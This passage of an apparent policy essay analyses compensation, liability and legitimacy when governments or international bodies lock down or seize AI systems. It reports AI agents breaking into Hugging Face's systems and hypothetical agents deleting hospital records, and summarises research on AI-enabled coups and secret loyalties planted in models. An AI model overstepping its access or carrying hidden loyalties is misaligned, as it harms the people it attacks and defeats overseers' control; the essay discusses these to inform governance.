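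The government has argued that an unlawful order weakens an owner's claim, because officials who exceed their authority are not acting for the United States, so the United States has taken nothing. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in 2024, in a case that landlords brought over the Covid-19 ban on evictions. It held that officials who carry out a statute in good faith can commit a taking even if they misread it, according to the ABA Journal. Duane Morris' *Landlords Can Pursue Takings Claims Against U.S. Government for COVID-Era Eviction Moratorium* (2025) reports that the court refused to rehear the case in June 2025. The 2024 decision also treated the ban as a physical taking, so the owner of a data center ordered to keep hosting a model could make a similar argument, even if no official entered the building.

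### Three possible awards for the same 30 days

Suppose a developer owns a data center that would rent for $3 million a day. The developer's model runs only there and earns $20 million a day after all costs except use of the site. An authority seizes the site and the model's weights for 30 days and returns both undamaged.

Under *Kimball Laundry*, the developer could claim $600 million, made up of $90 million in rent and $510 million for the $17 million a day that the model earned beyond the value of the site. This assumes that the model's $20 million a day was net earnings. If it was revenue, and $12 million of it went on electricity and staff that the authority paid for during the seizure, the total would fall to $240 million.

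The developer might get only the $90 million if it could have kept its customers. The government does not normally pay for the value of a business that the owner can move elsewhere. The laundry could not carry on elsewhere, but a developer with another copy of the weights perhaps could, by renting chips. A court might also award rent alone if a valid lockdown had already prevented the model from earning anything, because the developer could still have used the site for other work.

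A court could award the developer nothing if it treated the order as a regulation, a necessary act of destruction or a seizure of evidence, even though the developer would have lost 30 days of business however the order was classified.

| What the court finds | What it counts | Award |
|---|---|---|
| The authority took the site and the business | Rent, plus the model's net earnings beyond it | $600 million |
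| The authority took the site, but the business could move or was already under lockdown | Rent | $90 million |
| The authority only forbade a dangerous use, or acted from necessity | Nothing | $0 |

This gives officials a financial reason to prefer a lockdown, which is useful because a lockdown is less intrusive, but it may also tempt them to call a seizure something milder. In *Caltex*, the companies had a letter stating that the Army had "requisitioned" their terminals, but the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed such labels and looked at what the Army did. Congress could avoid much of the argument by promising payment in the statute, as it did for nuclear plants.

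If officials copied the weights, the developer could lose far more than 30 days' earnings. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property and that the government can take them by disclosing them. If the government disclosed the weights to a competitor, the developer could claim the value of its lost exclusivity, even after getting all its hardware back.

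### European and foreign owners

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of companies as well as people. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, though a strong public reason can justify paying less than the market price. If the state instead controls how the owner uses the property, it only has to strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's, and compensation is one factor in that balance.

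A temporary seizure can count as a control of use, for which the state may owe less. In 1987, British customs officers seized an Air Canada airliner at Heathrow after finding 331 kilograms of cannabis resin in its cargo, and returned it the same day for £50,000. The Court held in 1995, by five votes to four, that this was a proportionate control of use. A month-long seizure of a data center might therefore not entitle its owner to full compensation in Europe, even if it would in the United States. But if British ministers used their emergency powers to run a profitable site for many months without paying, they would probably violate the Convention unless they had formally suspended this protection.

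A foreign owner may also be able to bring a claim before international arbitrators under an investment treaty. These treaties require compensation for expropriation, but under the police-powers doctrine a state owes nothing for good-faith, nondiscriminatory regulation that serves a public purpose. In *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006), the arbitrators applied the doctrine to the takeover of IPB, a large failing bank. The Czech central bank had put IPB under forced administration, and the administrator sold its business to a competitor within days. The arbitrators found no expropriation, but held that the state had treated IPB unfairly by giving rival banks financial help that it denied to IPB.

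Other arbitrators have been less generous to states. In 2000 a tribunal held that Costa Rica's environmental reasons for taking a coastal estate did not reduce what it owed. In 2016, after India canceled a company's rights to satellite spectrum, another tribunal accepted that India needed 60 percent of the spectrum for essential security and required compensation for the rest. A tribunal could divide an AI seizure by time. If officials needed ten days to contain the danger and used the model for their own purposes for the other 20, the developer in the example might receive $400 million.

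### Harm before the order

Compensation covers what the state owes the owner, but victims may have claims against either one. Suppose a developer's AI agents break into a hospital's network on Monday and delete patient records. Officials seize the system on Wednesday, keep it running for ten days because power companies depend on it, then shut it down.

The seizure would not cancel the developer's liability for the deleted records. The hospital could sue for negligence if it could show that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the loss. American courts have barely tested such claims against AI developers, and many states limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. A deployer that gave the agents their task could also be liable, but the data center operator probably would not be unless it knew of the attack and ignored it.

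Individuals can claim compensation more easily under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. They have to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was negligent. The hospital could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim.

The seizure could still make the hospital's case harder. Officials would hold the logs the hospital needed as evidence, and the developer would have lost the income it would have used to pay damages. A statute could give victims access to the logs and let a court set aside part of the owner's compensation until it decides their claims.

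### Harm while the authority runs the system

Suppose that, under official control, the model sends a faulty instruction that damages the hospital's equipment. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, roughly as they could sue a private person under state law. But the act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if officials abused their discretion. Courts ask whether the officials had a choice, and whether public policy considerations could influence that kind of choice.

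*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) is an unusually close precedent. Federal regulators persuaded a troubled Texas savings institution to replace its managers and then became involved in its daily business, including hiring and the affairs of its subsidiaries. A shareholder, Thomas Gaubert, sued for $100 million, alleging negligence in both. The Supreme Court held that the discretionary function exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act can protect daily management as well as high-level planning, and that it protected the regulators' actions. The government could make the same argument about a decision to keep a seized model running for power companies.

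Officials lose this protection if they break a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit on behalf of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. His family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. Drafters of a seizure statute could use this precedent by requiring officials to test every update before installing it, which would let the hospital sue if they skipped the test. If the statute only told officials to act reasonably, the exception would probably protect most of what they did.

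The Federal Tort Claims Act does not make the government liable for the negligence of independent contractors. If the developer's staff kept running the model after a seizure, as mine managers did when the government seized coal mines in 1943, a court would have to decide whether they had become federal employees. That would depend mainly on how closely officials supervised their daily work. Until the court ruled, the government and the developer could each blame the other. The statute authorizing the seizure should therefore specify who is responsible for the staff's mistakes.

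The developer should not have to pay for official decisions, but it might still be liable for a fault it built into the model before the seizure. The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for acts that result from obeying an order under the Act. But in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that this protection does not require the government to reimburse a company that pays claims anyway.

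Individual officials rarely pay. Under a 1988 law, the United States replaces its employees as the defendant when someone sues them for negligence in their jobs, even if an exception to the government's liability then defeats the claim. Personal liability could make officials too cautious. In a footnote to *Caltex*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an old account of the fire of 1666, in which the Lord Mayor of London refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down because he feared being held liable for trespass, and half the city burned. The state can protect officials from lawsuits and still compensate victims by paying them itself.

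### Harm from the shutdown itself

Suppose the hospital used the model to read brain scans, and a stroke went undetected after officials switched the model off. The hospital did nothing wrong by using a lawful service, but its claims would be weak.

The developer could reply that it had to obey the order. Contract law generally excuses a party that cannot perform because of a government order, unless the party promised to bear that risk or its own fault led to the order. The hospital might therefore have a claim if the developer's negligence made the shutdown necessary, unless its contract excluded such claims.

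A claim against the government would face a 1923 Supreme Court precedent. In 1917 the government had requisitioned all the steel plate a company produced, which deprived a customer, the Omnia Commercial Company, of a profitable purchase contract. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so Omnia received no compensation. A negligence claim would probably fail too, because deciding to shut down a dangerous system is clearly a discretionary function. The patient could still sue the hospital for having no reasonable backup.

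French law offers a way to compensate the hospital. In 1934 France banned artificial cream to protect milk producers, and a dairy company, La Fleurette, had to stop selling one of its products. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, awarded it compensation in 1938 even though the state had done nothing unlawful, because the company had borne a special burden for everyone's benefit. An AI statute could create a similar right for hospitals and other essential services that lose a model without warning. Officials would then have a budgetary reason to consider what a lockdown costs the model's users.

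| Harm | Developer | Data center operator | State | Officials personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents delete records before the order | Damages for negligence or a defective product | Usually nothing, unless it knew | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| The model causes damage under official control | Damages for an earlier fault, not for official decisions | Damages for its own mistakes | Damages for negligence, unless an exception applies | Usually nothing |
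| The shutdown interrupts care | Usually nothing, unless its fault led to the order | Nothing if it had to obey | Usually nothing in the US; possible payment without fault in France | Usually nothing |

### Liability for failing to act

An authority could also face claims for failing to stop a system, but these are very hard to win in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally require a state to protect people from private violence, even when officials know of the danger. The discretionary-function exception also covers a failure to exercise discretion. American officials are therefore about as safe from lawsuits when they leave a dangerous model running as when they stop it.

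European states have a stronger duty to protect life. In April 1993, methane exploded at a garbage dump in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible in 2004 because officials knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk and did too little to prevent it. A European government that ignored credible evidence that AI agents were about to disable a hospital might be responsible on the same basis, but a vague warning that a model was becoming more capable would probably not be enough.

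Giving many people the power to act does not ensure that any of them will. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of a subway escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, with his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for over 20 minutes, but none pressed the stop button. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. South Korea's shutdown power has the same weakness because every central agency holds it. A statute could instead require one named official to decide whether to order a shutdown within a fixed time after receiving a report, and to record the reasons.

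### Orders from an international body

If an international body orders a lockdown and the host state's police carry it out, a victim must first establish whose act it was. The International Law Commission, a UN group of legal experts, addressed this in its 2011 Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations. The articles are not a treaty, but courts have relied on some of them. Under Article 7, when a state lends its officials to an organization, their conduct counts as the organization's if the organization has effective control over it. Effective control depends on who directed the particular act, even if someone else was formally in command.

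The European Court of Human Rights used a looser test in *Behrami* (2007). In March 2000 a group of boys in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before. One went off, killing a boy and blinding his brother. Their father blamed French troops in the NATO-led force for not marking or clearing the site. The Court attributed mine clearance to the UN mission in Kosovo. It also attributed the troops' conduct to the UN, because the Security Council kept "ultimate authority and control" over the operation. The Court had no jurisdiction over the UN, so it refused to hear the case. Critics objected that the Security Council had directed almost nothing on the ground.

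Dutch courts gave more weight to who had made the decisions. In July 1995, Dutch soldiers serving under the UN made Bosnian Muslim men leave the Dutch compound near Srebrenica, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for three of the deaths because the Dutch government had helped direct the evacuation and so had effective control, whether or not the UN did too.

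In 2019 the same court held the Netherlands liable for about 350 other men, but for only 10 percent of their families' losses, because it estimated that the men would have had a 10 percent chance of escaping the Bosnian Serbs if the soldiers had let them stay. Courts could use the same method when an authority wrongly delays an AI order. If a timely order would have had a 25 percent chance of preventing the harm, victims could recover a quarter of their losses.

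The Dutch approach seems better suited to AI facilities. If international inspectors told borrowed engineers which servers to disconnect, the international body would be responsible for any mistake. If the body only ordered the state to stop the site, and the police chose to cut power to the whole building, the state would be responsible because it controlled the harmful act. The body might still share responsibility for a bad order. Under Article 17, an organization is responsible if it circumvents its own obligations by requiring its members to do what it could not lawfully do itself.

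#### Immunity from lawsuits

Victims may have no court to go to, even if everyone agrees which organization was responsible. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti downstream from a camp of Nepalese UN peacekeepers, and it killed about 10,000 people. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but the UN never set one up, and in 2013 it rejected the victims' claims as "not receivable". A US appeals court held in 2016 that the UN would keep its immunity even if it had broken a duty to offer another remedy. The UN apologized later that year and announced a $400 million program for Haiti, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

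Some other organizations have less protection in American courts. Farmers and fishermen in Gujarat, India, sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private lending arm, over pollution from a coal-fired power plant it had helped finance. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the Supreme Court held 7–1 that a 1945 law gives such organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover many commercial activities. The plaintiffs still lost because lower courts decided their case was essentially about conduct in India.

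*Jam* would probably not help the owner of a data center that an international body had locked down, because closing a dangerous facility is an exercise of public power. It might help a customer who bought access to a model from the body that had seized it. But the founding treaty could give the body broader immunity, as the UN has, and Congress could write that immunity into American law.

### How an international body could pay

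A treaty could create a commission to decide claims, a fund to pay them, or a right to sue the organization in court. It could also combine these, since neither a commission's decision nor a court judgment would help victims much if there were no money to pay the claims.

The UN Compensation Commission shows that a claims body can handle millions of claims. The Security Council created it in 1991 to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It received about 2.7 million claims and awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. It paid fixed sums for many small claims and gave priority to individuals over companies and governments. But the Council had already declared Iraq liable, and the money came from Iraqi oil exports. An AI commission would first have to decide who was at fault, and its members would have to agree in advance on who would fund it. The UN commission also did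 not finish paying its awards until 2022, and compensation that slow would not help a hospital that needed to replace a seized system within a week.

An insurance pool could pay much sooner. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear plant operator buys private insurance, and after a large accident all operators contribute to a common fund, which together provide about $16 billion. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and total payments reached about $71 million. The law now also covers precautionary evacuations, so people can recover some costs even if no radiation is released. An AI pool could similarly cover a hospital's costs after a lockdown that turns out to be a false alarm.

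However, the nuclear fund spreads its cost over more than 90 reactors. If five leading AI developers had to provide $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, possibly just after the same fault had stopped all their models. A levy on data centers or cloud customers would spread the cost more widely. Insurers also have far less experience with AI accidents to use in setting premiums. The treaty would have to specify who counts as the operator during a seizure, because the nuclear rules put most of the liability on the plant's operator.

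Of these remedies, only a waiver of immunity gives victims an independent court. The EU treaties already require the Union to pay for damage its institutions cause, and the EU courts hear the claims. Claimants usually have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect them, so officials can make reasonable mistakes without creating liability. An AI treaty could adopt this standard for decisions to stop a system and hold the international body to a stricter one for damage it causes while running the system. The treaty should also name a single court, since judges in several countries might otherwise reach conflicting decisions about the same order.

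A court judgment against an international organization may be worthless if the organization has no money. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilize the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's House of Lords held in 1989 that creditors could not make its member states pay them. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects protects claimants better. If an international organization does not pay the compensation it owes within six months, the claimant state can demand it from those members that have joined the convention.

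## Whether such power is legitimate

An emergency shutdown can be lawful but not legitimate, or the reverse. Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have had statutory authority for the June letter that took two Claude models offline worldwide, but that would not show that one official should be able to do this without giving reasons. Conversely, an engineer who illegally cut the power to a data center to stop an attack on hospitals might well deserve thanks.

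Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. The two can differ, since a shutdown authority could be popular because it hides its mistakes, or unpopular because nobody notices the disasters it prevents. The dispute over emergency powers over AI is mostly about the normative sense.

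On their account, an institution has the right to rule if it meets two conditions. Its officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and the people subject to the rules must have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they agree with each rule. A club member who has promised to follow the rules has such a reason even if one of them seems silly. Emergency orders depend heavily on the second condition, because a data center operator who receives one cannot check the evidence before acting. The power would be nearly useless if operators obeyed only the orders they agreed with.

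### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, were thinking of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an international body legitimate, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimate authority to pass on. The consent of democracies counts for more, and they presume that a body is illegitimate without it. But that consent is not enough either, because a small democracy may have no practical choice but to join, and voters in a rich one can easily ignore harm to foreigners. A world democracy would solve that last problem, but the institutions and shared public debate it would need do not exist.

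They therefore propose a standard that is less demanding than full justice, on which people disagree. Besides the continuing consent of democratic states, it has four main parts:

- Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
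- Institutional integrity means that its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and goals.
- Contestation means that outsiders can get the information to challenge its decisions, its goals and the terms on which it answers for them, and that it can revise these in response.

The first three are matters of degree. An institution might fail one or two of them and still be legitimate, if the alternative were bad enough and the institution were able and willing to correct the fault. People who think AI could cause human extinction will want to rely on this exception. Without the condition about correcting faults, a frightening enough forecast could excuse almost any abuse.

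Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard of legitimacy for institutions that generally do not use force and need states' consent for their major actions. A body that could send people into a data center and take the model weights would be more like a state, so it should probably have to meet a higher standard.

### A regulator, a council and a UN agency

Three bodies that might order a lockdown are a national regulator acting under a statute, the American and Chinese council in the MIRI draft treaty, and a hypothetical UN agency with the power to halt training runs. The regulator can also claim authority from national elections, although foreigners who lose a service because of its orders cannot vote in them.

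The regulator, the council and the UN agency could all be morally acceptable, since most lockdowns would affect property and services. The regulator would not be acceptable if it kept cutting off hospitals without warning after learning that patients had died. The council has a more serious problem because its members could bomb chip clusters in countries that never joined. The UN agency could punish people without telling them why, a mistake the Security Council made with Yassin Abdullah Kadi.

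The council could offer the greatest benefit, since its two members have authority over most of the leading developers, but only when neither government vetoes a pause. A regulator can act faster within its own territory but has little power over copies abroad. The UN agency would cover the most countries, but it could not make the United States or China comply. Each body would also have to do better than the companies acting alone, and OpenAI did eventually stop its own agents in July.

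None of these bodies has a record by which to judge its integrity, but their procedures give some evidence of it. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if its procedures predictably defeat its purpose, and they give the Security Council's failure to stop mass atrocities as a possible example. A council that needs the agreement of the United States or China to find that country in breach has the same defect. The UN's Oil-for-Food Program let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for food and other supplies. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN overseers did not follow their own accountability procedures. Corruption would be even more dangerous in an agency that held model weights, because one bribed official could sell a copy.

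A national regulator does best on contestation if it answers to courts, a legislature and a free press. The council does worst because it would answer to two governments. Buchanan and Keohane point out a similar problem with the World Bank, which has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, since outsiders can reasonably assume the worst in both cases. Emergency orders need a partial exception to disclosure, covering details that would help attackers but not the reasons for the order.

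### Why a public authority should decide

Chatbot users have accepted the developer's terms. Hugging Face had accepted no such terms when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and neither have the patients of a hospital that an escaped agent might attack next. The developer decides how much risk to take and keeps much of the profit, while outsiders bear much of the harm. A public authority can at least claim to act on their behalf.

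A company is also poorly placed to judge its own emergency, because stopping costs it money and helps its competitors. When OpenAI's on-call staff looked into a warning on June 27, they advised against stopping the run, saying there was no need. They may have made an honest mistake, but someone outside the company would have had less reason to want the run to continue.

Two days before Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of any leading model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein notes that he also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering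 at the time. His proposal as quoted concerns deployment, so it does not show that he supports seizing a company's weights or data centers.

Opponents can answer that people who lose a service in a lockdown did not consent to that either. This objection is fairly weak for citizens of the country that orders the lockdown, because they can vote against the government and most can cope better with losing a service for a month than with a disabled hospital. It is much stronger for a Canadian company cut off by a US order, because neither the developer nor the US government had to ask Canadians for consent.

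The government may also have a financial stake in whether a developer is shut down. Adam Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. He also cites reports that senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with developers about taking shares or a portion of profits. A government that owned half of a developer would lose money by shutting it down and could gain by shutting down its rivals, so the objection to letting a company judge its own emergency would also apply to the government.

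### Error, favoritism, capture and lost innovation

Officials will sometimes shut down a safe model. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. Companies make mistakes too, and supporters of public power can argue that companies' mistakes can be harder to undo. An authority can lift a mistaken lockdown, but it may be impossible to recover an agent that has copied itself to thousands of computers. This is a good argument for brief lockdowns but a much weaker one for seizure, which may be hard to reverse if officials have copied the weights.

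Political favoritism is a more immediate worry after the government treated Anthropic and its rivals unequally in 2026. Rozenshtein calls the June letter "standardless" and thinks Congress should provide meaningful standards and a defined process. Supporters of a new statute can add that leaving the law alone does not protect companies, because officials already have powers they can abuse. But that argument is much stronger if the new law also limits export-control letters.

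Critics also suspect large developers of wanting rules that only they can afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against Amodei's proposal, which it compares to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. The charge is somewhat persuasive against mandatory testing before release, which costs a small developer proportionally more. It is less persuasive against an emergency power limited to the largest companies, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. A large developer could still exploit that power by reporting a competitor's faults and playing down its own.

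Thierer's main argument concerns innovation. He argues that companies discover which ideas work by competing, and that government ownership would replace this process with political decisions about which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. He makes the same objection to outright ownership ("hard" nationalization) and to "soft" forms such as equity stakes, and prefers broad taxes or generally applicable regulation.

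The objection that such power deters investment is stronger against permanent control than against a temporary lockdown. If a developer faces a one-in-ten chance each year of a 30-day lockdown, its expected loss is three days' revenue, or less than 1 percent of the year's total, although some customers might never come back. An order without an end date would deter investors much more because they could not put a limit on the loss, so a time limit protects innovation as well as liberty.

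### Who controls the strongest system

A government that seizes a leading AI system might use it to stay in power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. Such AI could replace those people, so a leader who controlled it would need far fewer supporters.

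They identify three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly install systems that obey only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, which would pass its tests and later act on that loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a takeover. These methods can reinforce each other, since a person with exclusive access could order the AI to build secret loyalties into its successors.

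Davidson and colleagues cite a projection that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Nobody knows how much computation the human brain performs, but estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion AI systems around the clock.

Seizure could increase the danger by giving one government exclusive access. The risk would be greatest if officials stopped every other developer but kept running the seized system. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. If that happened, a four-month lockdown of competitors could leave the state's system years ahead, with nobody outside the project able to audit it properly. Davidson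 and colleagues also warn that leaders could deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight from legislatures or the public.

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that governments increase oversight of AI projects rather than leave everything to the companies. It considers executives of those projects the people most likely to insert secret loyalties into AI systems. It recommends avoiding a single centralized project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. The danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper was published, and the paper makes no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. But legislatures may not have time to add safeguards once such systems exist.

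#### Expropriation and the answer to it

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take over the AI companies without compensating their owners. He distrusts the owners and argues that the public can't tell whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, which he reads as allowing a model to cause up to 50 deaths or risk up to $1 billion in damage before regulators may block it. He considers control of such a technology a question of sovereignty and says the government can use the Defense Production Act to take control.

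That authority no longer includes a power to requisition companies, and the Constitution generally requires the government to pay for property it takes. Ackerman's proposal would therefore need new legislation and probably a constitutional amendment. He could still be right about legitimacy, since existing property law may not suit a technology that endangers everyone. The stronger objection is that expropriation would move the technology from several competing companies, whose owners he distrusts, to a single executive branch, whose security establishment he also fears.

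*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests how Congress could limit the leaders of such a project, but takes no position on whether the government should create one. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause themselves. Staff could also raise concerns anonymously through a representative, under a procedure that must resolve the dispute. These checks would restore some of the human ability to refuse that Davidson and colleagues fear losing, as long as the project still employed enough people.

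A lockdown that stopped everyone, including governments, would avoid giving one state this advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favor an internationally coordinated halt partly for this kind of reason. Both work at MIRI, which also produced the draft treaty. They judge the risk of a harmful permanent order, such as a global authoritarian regime, to be high if the United States runs a national project and medium if the world agrees to a halt. Even these supporters of a halt do not rate the risk as low, because any authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere could also be hard to remove.

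### States and citizens outside the decision

A council of two governments would leave almost every country without a vote. Other states could join the MIRI treaty, but the council could then change the treaty's terms without their agreement. Similar arrangements have caused lasting resentment. India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all others to have them. Many countries already have little say over AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

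Buchanan and Keohane offer a partial defense of such a council. They reject requiring every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. They also argue that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting alone than from those states acting within an institution. A country without advanced AI might therefore prefer a flawed council to an unrestrained race between the United States and China. This defense works only if the council restrains its two members, and their vetoes make that doubtful. Giving other democracies some votes, or at least a right to petition an independent reviewer, would make the council easier to defend, though probably slower.

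Public opinion is relevant to legitimacy in the sociological sense. In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, or to develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. This shows broad support for regulation, but the question did not mention a shutdown, who would order it, or what users would lose. People who want safety rules might still object to a particular administration turning off a service they use every day. The survey also predates the attacks and government orders of 2026, which could have moved opinion either way.

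### Why some emergency powers last

An emergency power that was justified when officials first used it can become illegitimate if they keep it after the danger has passed. *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, by the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, examines six cases in which international bodies took on exceptional powers during a crisis. In four cases the powers became permanent or grew, and in the other two they came under new restrictions.

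| Body | Crisis | Power it took on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Terrorism after September 11, 2001 | Imposing general, open-ended laws on all states | Became permanent |
| UN Security Council | Terrorism after September 11, 2001 | Sanctions on listed suspects, with no legal remedy | Restricted |
| Eurozone governments and EU institutions | Euro crisis, 2010 | Emergency loans tied to harsh austerity | Became permanent |
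| European Central Bank | Euro crisis, 2010 | Acting as lender of last resort to governments | Became permanent and grew |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | SARS, 2003 | Emergency measures that infringed states' sovereignty | Written into international health rules in 2005 |
| World Health Organization | Swine flu, 2009 | Emergency measures after declaring a pandemic | Restricted |

Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to whether supporters of each power could persuade others that it was proportionate. They had to argue that the threat made the power necessary, the measures worked, and the costs were acceptable. In his summary of the book, *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations), he stresses that outside conditions affect the result more than the speakers' eloquence or position. For instance, people find arguments from necessity more convincing while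 they still feel threatened, and arguments about cost more convincing when a measure violates individual rights.

The two Security Council cases are a good test of this explanation because the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers. When the Council debated another general law in 2004, supporters warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and dismissed objections based on the UN Charter as "legal niceties". Fear of terrorism was still high, and the law intruded only on the rights of states. The sanctions lists, by contrast, denied a hearing to the people named on them, and the strongest challenges came between 2006 and 2012, after the fear had receded. Campaigners, sympathetic governments and the EU's courts then won procedural improvements that the most powerful states had not wanted.

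The WHO cases differ mainly in how the diseases turned out. Many governments thought the SARS measures had worked, so they made them part of the ordinary rules. Swine flu proved mild, and critics called the emergency measures excessive and futile. The euro crisis is harder to explain by persuasion alone. The loan program survived widespread public opposition, and Kreuder-Sonnen attributes this partly to the institutional power of those who ran it.

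Vabulas (2020), in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, reviews the book largely favorably but raises several objections. A power that survives a crisis may just be a sensible reform, if the old rules were inadequate. The book's theory may amount to the unsurprising claim that small changes last and large ones do not. Persuasion may matter only when powerful states allow it to. She also asks why some organizations fail to use emergency powers when they need them, which the book can't answer because it studies six cases where organizations did use them. The cases support a plausible account of how powers last, but they are too few to predict what would happen to an AI body.

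If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, an AI emergency power could easily last too long. Most lockdowns would intrude on companies and states, so opponents would lack the sympathetic individual victims who helped bring about reform of the sanctions lists. Secret orders would make opposition harder still. A powerful government could also use the international body for its own ends, which he considers one of the main dangers.

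An AI authority could also lose a power that it still needs. Officials who act sensibly on small probabilities of disaster will mostly raise false alarms. As with swine flu, the public will see the burden of the response but no catastrophe. Even a successful early lockdown may look unnecessary, because nobody will see the harm it prevented. After the SARS outbreak, by contrast, everyone could see what the disease had already done. An AI authority would therefore be wise to publish its estimates and reasoning once it is safe, since otherwise the public will judge its orders only by the outcome.

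Kreuder-Sonnen notes that international bodies tend to use emergency powers informally and in secret because their founding treaties don't provide for them. This is a reason to write emergency powers over AI, and their limits, into a treaty before a crisis. Vabulas suggests also looking at informal groups, since states can use them to expand their powers under fewer rules. The channel for AI incidents between the United States and China could become such a group if the two governments began using it to agree on shutdowns. They could then acquire much of the power of the proposed council without a treaty, a vote or a court that could review their decisions.
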